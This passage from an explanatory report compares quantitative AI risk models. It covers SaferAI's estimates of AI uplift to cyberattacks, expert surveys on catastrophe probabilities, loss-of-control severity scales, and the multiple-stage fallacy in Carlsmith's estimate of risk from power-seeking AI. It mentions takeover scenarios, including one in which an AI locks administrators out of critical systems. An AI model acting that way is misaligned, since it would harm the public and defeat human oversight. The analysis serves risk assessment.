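They keep the first two factors separate because AI could attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster. They break the probability of success into steps, each conditional on the one before. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or taking data out of it. They include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack.

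Some steps can succeed in more than one way. An OR gate lets the attacker try every method, while a CHOICE gate allows only one, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the victim. If two independent methods each work 30 percent of the time, the step succeeds 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 percent of the time under OR and 30 percent under CHOICE.

Modelers must judge how finely to divide the steps. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and for modelers to match to a test of an AI system. But each division requires the modeler to name particular routes to success and leave out others. Modelers often add a small "leak" probability for unlisted routes. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which lowers their estimates.

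The third step is to estimate a baseline for each factor, assuming attackers get no real help from AI. For ransomware attacks on small companies, Murray and colleagues assume 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success. Multiplying these gives roughly $102 million in damage a year.

Some inputs rest on thin evidence. The damage estimate includes $165,000 for the ransom, which assumes that 30 percent of victims pay an average of $550,000. The researchers derived the $550,000 from a survey that reported an average payment of $106,000. They treated the $106,000 as a median and multiplied it by about five, because in an earlier survey the mean ransom *demand* was about five times the median. Most of the damage, however, comes from recovery costs, which they took more directly from survey data. As a check, they calculated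 that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year before costs, which they found plausible.

To bring AI into the model, the researchers needed a *key risk indicator*, a measurement they could use to set a parameter. They chose benchmarks, which anyone can rerun cheaply on a new system. Trials that compare people with and without AI help would be more informative, but they are expensive and quickly go out of date. The team considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two on which AI systems in 2025 still failed many tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them.

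Each factor is tied to one of the two benchmarks, and the match is sometimes poor. Ransom size is tied to Cybench because some Cybench tasks involve cryptography, and better encryption might give attackers more leverage. The researchers admit that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing relies on.

No data connect a benchmark score to the number of criminal groups, so experts have to estimate the connection. The researchers name a benchmark task and ask the experts to suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, and that attackers have full access to the system. Each expert then estimates the factor under those conditions, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts discuss their answers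 and estimate again. The ransomware model had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert gave 50 sets of answers. One scenario takes eight weeks and costs $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the work on the online forum LessWrong.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation that uses distributions fitted to each expert's answers. Each run selects one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together in the same run.

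### A worked example

Suppose small criminal groups extort money from regional clinics. All the numbers here are invented. An attempt has three steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 without AI, so the whole attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.1. An AI system raises the first probability to 0.8 and the second to 0.5 but doesn't help with the third. The whole attempt then succeeds with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

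| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 24 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 75 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Probability of success | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 46% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 | 15% |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $90 million | 4.5 | 100% |

The shares in the last column are calculated using logarithms. The four ratios multiply to 4.5, so their logarithms add up to log 4.5, and each factor's share is its logarithm divided by that total. For the probability of success, this is log 2 ÷ log 4.5, or 46 percent. Murray and colleagues divide up the uplift in the same way, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit.

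Suppose that the 0.2 and the $250,000 are averages of two experts' estimates. One expert expects a success probability of 0.1 and damage of $200,000, and the other expects 0.3 and $300,000. Their expected damages per attempt are $20,000 and $90,000, which average $55,000. With 24 × 75 = 1,800 attempts, the yearly total is $99 million. If the computer instead paired the probabilities and damages at random, the average would be $50,000 per attempt and the total $90 million. Keeping each expert's answers together therefore raises the estimate by 10 percent here.

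### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best AI systems of October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that can solve every task on both benchmarks. They asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. These nine gave estimates only for the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight risk models, the team used language models as simulated experts.

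The table shows how the AI of late 2025 changed expected damage in each scenario.

| Scenario | Attacker | Expected damage | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through phishing | OC1 | Up, by the largest ratio | Large rise in the number of attacks |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | OC2 | Up | Large rise in the number of attacks, but no better chance of success |
| Theft and sale of access to networks | OC2 | Up | At least one factor fell |
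| Attacks that overload a company's servers | OC3 | Up | At least one factor fell |
| Ransomware, small company | OC3 | Up | More groups and more successful attacks |
| Ransomware, large company | OC3 | Down | Better chance of success, but less expected from ransoms |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | OC4 | Up | Successful attacks rose more than at large sites |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | OC4 | Up | Little help with the hardest technical work |
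| Espionage by a state | OC5 | Down | All four factors fell |

The two decreases are doubtful. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. When a baseline has a long tail of very high values, cutting off the tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. This may explain some of the apparent fall in risk.

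No single factor explains the uplift across the nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to limited infrastructure and the greater chance of attracting the police. The uplift was not consistently larger for amateurs or for professionals.

The team published most of its uplift estimates only as charts, but it gave figures for ransomware attacks on small companies. The simulated experts' most likely number of groups was 10 at baseline, 12 with the AI of 2025 and 18 with the hypothetical system. Attempts per group were 200, about 215 and about 250, respectively. The most likely yearly damage was $103 million with the AI of 2025, and 90 percent of the simulated results lay between $9 million and $1.7 billion. With the hypothetical system, it was $196 million, and the corresponding range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

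The $103 million and the baseline of $102 million are calculated differently, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The researchers measure uplift by comparing averages. On this measure, the human experts expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger, so the estimates from the eight models without human input may be too low.

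The human estimates also suggest that the main obstacles to an attack change as AI improves. Without AI, attackers failed more often at gaining wider permissions inside a network than at moving between machines. With the AI of 2025, they failed more often at moving between machines, because AI helped a great deal with permissions and little with movement. A company planning its security budget could use this result even if it distrusted the dollar figures. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

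In all nine models, the researchers assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so developers' safeguards do not reduce the estimated risk. The researchers could add the probability of getting around the safeguards as another factor, but they left it out because determined attackers could still succeed. They also assume that defenders do not respond, though in reality defenders could use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses.

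### A Bayesian network for risk thresholds

SaferAI's cyber models are simple Bayesian networks. Each attack step depends only on a benchmark and on the success of the previous step. The researchers can use these networks to calculate the total, but not how likely one step is given the outcome of any other.

Jackson and colleagues propose richer networks that would show how close an AI system is to a risk threshold. Each node is a variable with a few possible states. One node might be the quality of the material the system produces for an attacker, with "expert-level" as one state. Others might cover the system's autonomy, the attackers' behavior and the defenses. Analysts would set the probabilities from benchmarks, incident records and expert judgment. A final node represents the threshold, with states such as Low, Medium, High and Intolerable.

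In a small network invented to illustrate the calculation, the risk depends on whether the AI writes expert-level phishing messages (probability 0.5) and whether it can run a whole campaign by itself (0.2), and the two are independent. The probability that the risk is Intolerable is 0.6 if both are true, 0.1 if only one is true, and 0 if neither is.

| Expert-level messages? | Runs campaigns alone? | Probability of this case | Intolerable in this case | Product |
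|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Yes | No | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| No | No | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.11. If a new test shows that the system can run campaigns alone, only the first and third rows remain possible, and the probability of Intolerable rises to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. A regulator that required this probability to stay below 0.2 would conclude that the system had crossed the threshold. The regulator cannot derive this limit from the network, and Jackson and colleagues write that how much risk is intolerable is a question for society, not statistics.

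Analysts can also reason backward. If they learn only that the risk has become Intolerable, the probability that the system can run campaigns alone rises from 0.2 to (0.06 + 0.01) ÷ 0.11, or about 0.64.

The difficulty is again that the tables grow exponentially with the number of causes. Each yes-or-no cause doubles the number of rows and each four-state cause quadruples it, so six four-state causes require 4⁶ = 4,096 rows. If the node itself has four states, each row needs three probabilities (the fourth follows because they add up to 1), for a total of 12,288 numbers. Murray and colleagues faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Each benchmark had five levels, so making a factor depend on both benchmarks would have required 25 sets of estimates instead of five. They therefore used one benchmark per factor.

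They suggest intermediate variables as a possible remedy. In the case with six causes, an analyst could group them into two sets of three and summarize each set with a new four-state variable. The two summaries need 64 rows each and the final node needs 16, for a total of 144. This grouping adds the structural assumption that the causes in each set matter only through their summary.

Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation can be combined, and both need expert estimates when historical data is missing. SaferAI, for example, runs a Monte Carlo simulation on a Bayesian network and takes many of the distributions from experts. Jackson and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they prefer networks partly because simulation usually requires historical data to set the distributions. The better argument for networks is that analysts can update them as evidence arrives. That requires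 a steady supply of evidence, and Jackson and colleagues warn that some of it may be biased, since security companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate threats.

### Broad bands and flowcharts

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can justify exact probabilities for events with no precedent. They adapt the methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries, but ask assessors to choose one band for the likelihood of each harm and another for its severity. The bands span orders of magnitude, so a likelihood band might run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The severity bands range from marginal to globally catastrophic.

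SaferAI begins with a short list of attacks, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues begin with the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances, meaning what it can reach and act on. Assessors trace the possible consequences of each of these forward into society. They also start from a harm and trace backward to the features of the system that could contribute to it. Tracing in both directions can reveal gaps. For example, an assessor working only forward from a system's skill at writing code might never consider food shortages, but starting from food shortages might lead them to ask which software runs the ports. Assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgment in a workbook, which combines the results in a report card.

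This approach covers more risks than nine scenarios can, and it applies to accidents as well as misuse. Murray and colleagues comment that it could generate an overwhelming number of scenarios. Bands also hide some disagreements and exaggerate others. In the example above, assessors who put the chance of a harm at 0.2 and 0.9 percent would choose the same band, while assessors who put it at 0.9 and 1.1 percent would choose different ones. Multiplying bands also compounds errors. If an assessor knows each of the three probabilities in Wisakanto and colleagues' formula (the one behind the blackout example) only to within a factor of ten, the product could vary by a factor of a thousand.

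Ze Shen Chin leaves out numbers altogether. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone cause the harm on purpose? |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? |
| Entity | Does the risk come from people, AI systems or both? |
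| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from several interacting? |
| Linearity | Does it follow a direct chain, or feedback loops and cascades? |
| Reach | Does it mainly affect those involved, or outsiders too? |
| Order | Is it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? |

The answers help identify suitable safeguards. For example, checking customers' identities can help against deliberate misuse but does little about accidents. Chin then names a hazard, an event and a consequence for each of six risks, and draws a flowchart of the steps between them. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI system with relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

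These profiles also require judgment. Chin classifies the reach of such an attack as internal, meaning it mainly affects those involved. Most of the victims would have had nothing to do with the attack, so another analyst could easily choose the opposite. Still, a flowchart can cover risks that nobody knows how to quantify, including a gradual loss of human control. SaferAI's researchers say they are taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

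### Many narrow questions or one broad one?

SaferAI's LessWrong post started a dispute about whether these steps improve the estimate. A commenter, Fabien, suggested describing the AI system to cybersecurity experts in detail and asking them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could use everything they knew about the system, including things that benchmark scores do not capture. They could also account for more profitable attacks attracting more criminals and for companies improving their defenses after heavy losses.

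In the clinic example, AI raises the expected damage per attempt from $20,000 to $50,000. If this attracted 40 groups instead of 24, the yearly total would be $150 million, compared with $90 million in the table. If the clinics then halved the probability of success by strengthening their defenses, the total would fall to $75 million. SaferAI's method treats the factors as independent, so its simulation includes neither reaction unless the experts happened to allow for it in their separate answers.

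SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* replies that experts in SaferAI's workshops found narrow questions easier to think about and agreed on them more readily. It cites a textbook that lists three studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question down led to better judgments. It adds that a direct answer does not show which part of an attack contributes most to the risk, which is one of the main things the researchers want to learn.

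Fabien found the point about agreement unconvincing, arguing that experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that a model chosen by the organizers hides this disagreement. SaferAI's researchers answer that experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions help rule this out. They concede that an average over many imagined attacks might be more accurate than an estimate based on one fixed scenario, and that whatever they gain from narrow questions may be lost when they combine the answers.

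Narrow questions are better supported as a way to find where risk comes from than as a way to estimate its size. The studies that SaferAI's researchers cite are old, and the researchers are unsure whether the findings apply to models like theirs. They would like to ask experts both narrow questions and direct questions about the overall risk in the same scenario, then use the direct answers to see where their breakdown is unrealistic. So far, they have lacked the time to do this and the money to pay the experts.

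## Do different models estimate the same outcome?

Two experts who give the same overall probability may be estimating very different outcomes. In 2022, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10 percent. CBS News (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, reported the same figure for human extinction. In an MIT survey, experts' average estimate of the chance of "catastrophic" harm within five years was 10 percent or more for each of 18 risks, and any loss above $100 billion counted as catastrophic. Readers can easily treat all three as estimates of P(doom) ("probability of doom"), a term that Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls suddenly mainstream.

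Surveys like MIT's are not risk pathway models, but modelers use them to set parameters and check totals, so a mismatch in the survey questions carries over into the models.

### What counts as a catastrophe

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a Delphi study published in June 2026. The researchers questioned 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds in late 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, the raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. The average probability they gave to catastrophic harm by 2030, assuming no new safeguards, was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest,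 at 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development.

*These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, 2026) reported this as a 20 percent chance that AI would either acquire the ability to make dangerous weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". But an expert who expected a $150 billion disruption and no deaths would have chosen the same level. Combining the 18 risks would also be a mistake. If each had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. The researchers did not ask for this joint probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

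The Forecasting Research Institute used a higher threshold in the ninth wave of its recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as one in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. That is roughly 800 million people, or 800 times MIT's threshold. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe of this size a 0.3 percent chance by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100.

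The same survey included a much smaller event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) and 35 percent among the public. The experts' answers for 2050 therefore range from 2 to 62 percent, depending on the outcome. The two surveys also pair $100 billion in damage with very different death tolls, 50 in LEAP and a million in the MIT survey.

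No fixed factor converts an estimate of one outcome into an estimate of another. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated the chances of human extinction and of a catastrophe by 2100. Ezra Karger, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave 20 percent for catastrophe from any cause and 6 percent for extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. Catastrophe was therefore about three times as likely as extinction in the experts' estimates and nine times as likely in the superforecasters'.

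Even when two estimates cover different outcomes, a reader can sometimes tell whether comparing them overstates or understates the disagreement. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute contrasts the LEAP experts' 2 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2050 with a 25 percent chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Almost any extinction would also meet the experts' definition of a catastrophe, so his answer to their question should be 25 percent or higher, and the comparison understates the disagreement.

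Even the term "existential catastrophe" has several meanings. In an earlier project, the institute limited it to extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Carlsmith would almost certainly count permanent AI rule over a large and comfortable human population as an existential catastrophe, but the institute's definition would exclude it.

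### Five years or forty-nine

Carlsmith's original 5 percent covers the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, whereas MIT's experts looked five years ahead. To compare such figures, analysts often assume that the risk is the same every year. If the total probability over *n* years is *p*, then:

```
yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)
```

The formula holds because humanity has to get through each of the *n* years safely. For Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent over 49 years, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.95^(1/49), or about 0.1 percent. For a 10 percent risk over five years, it is 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 2.1 percent. The five-year estimate has twice the total risk of Carlsmith's but about 20 times the yearly risk. At that yearly rate, the total risk over 49 years would be about 64 percent.

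Constant risk is a doubtful assumption for AI. The danger Carlsmith describes is close to zero until someone can build APS systems, and it could fall again if developers learn to control them. If his whole 5 percent risk came between 2045 and 2070, the yearly risk would be zero before 2045 and about 0.2 percent during those 25 years.

Forecasts for several dates can show this kind of curve. On September 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected four leading AI models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity. The yearly risks below are calculated from their median answers.

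| Period | Probability by the end of the period | Implied yearly risk during it |
|---|---|---|
| Next 12 months | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| From then to the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 6% | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% |

The human experts' medians in LEAP are much flatter and stay between 0.06 and 0.09 percent a year, so constant risk is a fair approximation of their views.

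Converting a five-year risk to a 49-year risk can give the wrong answer even if the true risk is constant over time, because nobody knows what it is. Suppose the five-year risk is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent, for an average of 10 percent. Over 49 years, the risk is zero in the first case and 89 percent in the second, for an average of 44 percent. Converting the 10 percent average directly would give 64 percent, which is much too high.

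Even a correct conversion would only align the dates. The yearly estimates would still be for different outcomes, a $100 billion loss and permanent disempowerment, so the twentyfold ratio doesn't mean that MIT's experts were more worried than Carlsmith.

### Which causes count as AI

Suppose terrorists use a chatbot to help design a pathogen, and the pandemic kills a billion people. Carlsmith's estimate leaves this out because the AI did what its users wanted. In MIT's survey, the pandemic could fall under two of the 24 risks (weapons and dangerous capabilities). A LEAP panelist would have to decide whether AI had "directly caused" the deaths.

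Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the panel gave a 15 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10 percent chance of one related to AI. The panelists disagreed about which catastrophes count as related to AI. Some wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, while others treated the familiar dangers as separate. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how likely a nuclear war is and how it would start, but give different figures for AI risk because only one of them counts a war that began with a faulty AI warning system.

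### What the estimate assumes about safeguards and progress

MIT's experts answered every severity question under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
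| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent (the other two were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment), and all 24 stayed above 5 percent. The researchers described the mitigations briefly to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

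To turn the two columns into a forecast, a reader also has to judge how likely the safeguards are. A reader who gave the mitigations a 60 percent chance and business as usual 40 percent would estimate the risk from dangerous capabilities at 0.4 × 21.5 + 0.6 × 12, or about 16 percent. Carlsmith's estimate already includes such a judgment, since he allowed for people responding to early accidents. SaferAI's cyber models are closer to business as usual but make one harsher assumption, that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system.

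LEAP instead conditions its estimates on the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Assumed AI progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A journalist who quoted the 10 percent without its condition would double the experts' actual forecast for 2100.

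### Probability or dollars per year

SaferAI's researchers report expected damage per year, which can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe without knowing how the damage is distributed. A 10 percent chance over five years of a disaster costing $100 billion gives an expected damage of $2 billion a year. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the expected damage is $200 billion a year. But an expected $2 billion a year could also come entirely from small frauds, with no chance of a catastrophe.

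Forecasters must also decide whether to add up small losses. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Five such years would exceed MIT's $100 billion threshold without any single disaster. MIT's researchers raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already do more damage than that every year. LEAP's experts avoided the problem by forecasting the yearly total. Their median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. These totals include crimes that involve no AI, so the $24 billion difference is a better guide to AI's effect than either total.

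### Why "AGI" cannot stand in for "APS system"

Takeover models start with the arrival of some kind of advanced AI, and an author who has no forecast for that kind may use one made for a different kind. Most forecasts are about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), and far fewer are about Carlsmith's APS systems. Participants in a workshop on the MTAIR model compared these terms with a third, *transformative AI*, and found that each is defined by a different test.

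| Term | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AGI | The system passes certain tests, such as convincing expert judges that it is human, and matches people on enough intellectual tasks |
| Transformative AI | The system changes the world drastically, through very rapid economic growth or through destruction |
| APS system | The system plans, understands what it could gain from power, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power |

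An AI that matched people at every task requiring less than a minute of thought might meet a loose definition of AGI but be unable to plan a takeover. Transformative AI depends partly on the economy, so a shortage of factories could delay it for years after a dangerous system existed. Researchers also disagree about the order in which these systems will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI. Matthew Barnett, another forecaster, expects AGI to come first, and APS systems to arrive before transformative AI or at the same time.

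Definitions of AGI also vary. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of LEAP's panelists vote that it exists. The median expert expects this by 2050.

Using an AGI forecast in Carlsmith's first premise requires two more probabilities, the chance that APS systems are feasible if AGI exists and the chance that they are feasible if it does not. Suppose these are 70 percent and 30 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2070 is 80 percent. The probability of the premise is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 percent, and multiplying by Carlsmith's other numbers gives a total risk of 4.9 percent. Entering the 80 percent directly would give 6.3 percent.

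### A common scale for loss of control

"Loss of control", the central event in the bowtie model, can mean anything from a coding agent deleting a database to human extinction. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues tried to place such events on common scales. They found 40 scenarios in 130 works that detailed how the harm would come about and met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They could estimate a dollar cost for 12 of these scenarios, using existing studies of similar disasters or their own rough calculations.

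They rated each scenario for *severity*, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They compare interrupting it to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones back up. Both ratings use the estimated cost:

```
score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) ÷ log10(550 trillion)
```

A cost of $1 scores 0, a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase adds about 7 points. Events below $1.4 billion, or 62 points, are "deviations". The researchers took this boundary from the inflation-adjusted level at which the US government treats a cyberattack on data as a national event. Events at the top, such as extinction, are "strict" loss of control, and everything between is "bounded". Four of the 12 scenarios are strict and eight are bounded. In one bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators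 out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the systems offline. The least costly scenario costs about $30 billion and the most costly about 18,000 times as much, although all 12 might be described as loss of control.

The same formula can locate the thresholds in the two surveys if we assign a dollar value to a death. In its AI-model forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death.

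| Outcome | Score at the dollar threshold | Score at the death threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, smaller event | 75 ($100 billion) | 55 (50 deaths) |
| MIT, catastrophic harm | 75 ($100 billion) | 84 (1 million deaths) |
| LEAP, global catastrophe | None | 103 (800 million deaths) |

The score of 103 shows a weakness at the top of the scale. At $2.2 million per death, a pandemic that killed 250 million people, about 3 percent of humanity, would score 100, the same as extinction. Stix and colleagues describe their upper boundary as illustrative. The logarithmic scale also compresses the differences that matter most, so a disaster half as costly as extinction scores 98.

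A more basic problem is that severity and persistence always get the same score. Few scenarios include information about persistence, so the researchers could not estimate it separately and used one cost for both. As a result, every point on their chart lies on a diagonal line. A one-day market crash and ten years of contaminated water would get identical scores if they cost the same. The researchers consider the two measures nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, but a second scale adds information only where the measures differ.

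The choice of scenarios also affects the results. Extinction makes up a third of the sample, perhaps because its harm is easier to estimate than that of most disasters. When a scenario had no clear location, the researchers assumed the United States, but the same blackout would do a different amount of harm in another country. They left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain, so Carlsmith's endpoint has no score in cases where people survive.

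The scales contain no probabilities, so an analyst who wanted to compare totals from several models would still have to ask each author for the chance of an event above a given score by a given year.

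## How does a model's structure change its result?

Two models with the same endpoint can give different totals because they divide the path into different numbers of steps. Suppose one author thinks a catastrophe requires six events and gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The total is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. A second author describes the same path in three steps, also gives each one 80 percent, and gets 51 percent.

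Suppose one author divides a risk pathway into six short steps, another divides it into three long ones, and both give every step a probability of 80 percent. The first author's total is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, and the second's is 0.8³, or 51 percent. This difference may not reflect any disagreement about the world. If each long step covers two short ones, the matching probability for a long step is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent, and 0.64³ is also 26 percent. The second author got a higher total by giving each long step the probability that the first author gave each short one.

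### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, warns that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough stages on the way to it, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50 percent chance, for an overall chance of about 2 percent. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's estimates implied a 25 percent chance that Trump would pass the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent.

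Trump's nomination doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong, since an event with that probability should happen one time in fifty. The gap between 25 and 74 percent is better evidence, because it concerns what Silver should have expected of the later stages once Trump had passed the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky blames three habits. First, people multiply unconditional probabilities, or they try to condition on the earlier stages but adjust their estimates too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing one. Second, they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, since "90 percent" sounds overconfident even when it is correct.

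Defenders of step-by-step estimates reply that multiplying conditional probabilities is a rule of probability that holds for any number of steps, so if the conditional probabilities are right, adding steps doesn't change the total. Jeff Kaufman made a version of this reply when Yudkowsky criticized his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman said he had conditioned every probability on the earlier steps and had left out alternative routes because he found them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy.

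Those conditional probabilities are hard to get right. Suppose that institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI, and that a catastrophe requires six safeguards to fail. Each safeguard fails 20 percent of the time if the institutions are competent and 80 percent of the time if they are not. Each therefore has a 50 percent chance of failing when considered alone, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6 percent. But each failure makes it more likely that the institutions are incompetent, and so that the next safeguard will fail too. The correct conditional probabilities are 50, 68, 76, 79, 80 and 80 percent, and their product is 13 percent, about eight times as high.

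An author who claims to have conditioned each step on the earlier ones may not have done so. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, makes this criticism of a five-stage estimate by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger gave a 90 percent chance that people will build superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30 percent chance that better methods also fail, a 40 percent chance that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80 percent chance that it can then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6 percent. The blogger knew about Yudkowsky's objection and wrote that he had conditioned each stage on the failure of the earlier safeguards. Harms replies that the blogger still fell back on general uncertainty at each stage instead of picturing the specific world in which those safeguards had failed.

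Harms also shows that the error can raise an estimate of risk. To survive a century with superintelligence, humanity has to survive every year of it. Someone who gives each year a 99 percent chance of survival because that sounds reasonable ends up with a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over the century. Moderate guesses therefore lower the estimated probability of whichever outcome requires every step, which in this case is survival.

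Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* If people assign a probability of about 50 percent to anything uncertain, the result of a model with *n* required steps tends toward 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent is between these, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format.

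In his replies alongside the comments, Carlsmith accepts that shared causes can link the premises, but he does not accept that dividing an argument into steps is wrong in itself. Some predictions do need many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument where its uncertainties are actually separate. He considers at least three to be separate: whether the AI arrives, whether alignment is hard, and whether people fail to cope.

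The defenders are right about the mathematics, but people do choose numbers in the way the critics describe. An author can test for this problem by estimating the same outcome again with fewer steps. Carlsmith's total barely changed when he did this, while Soares's own rough numbers gave 77 percent with three steps and 69 percent with six. Neither result is conclusive, because both men already had an answer in mind.

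### Conditions for catastrophe or conditions for survival

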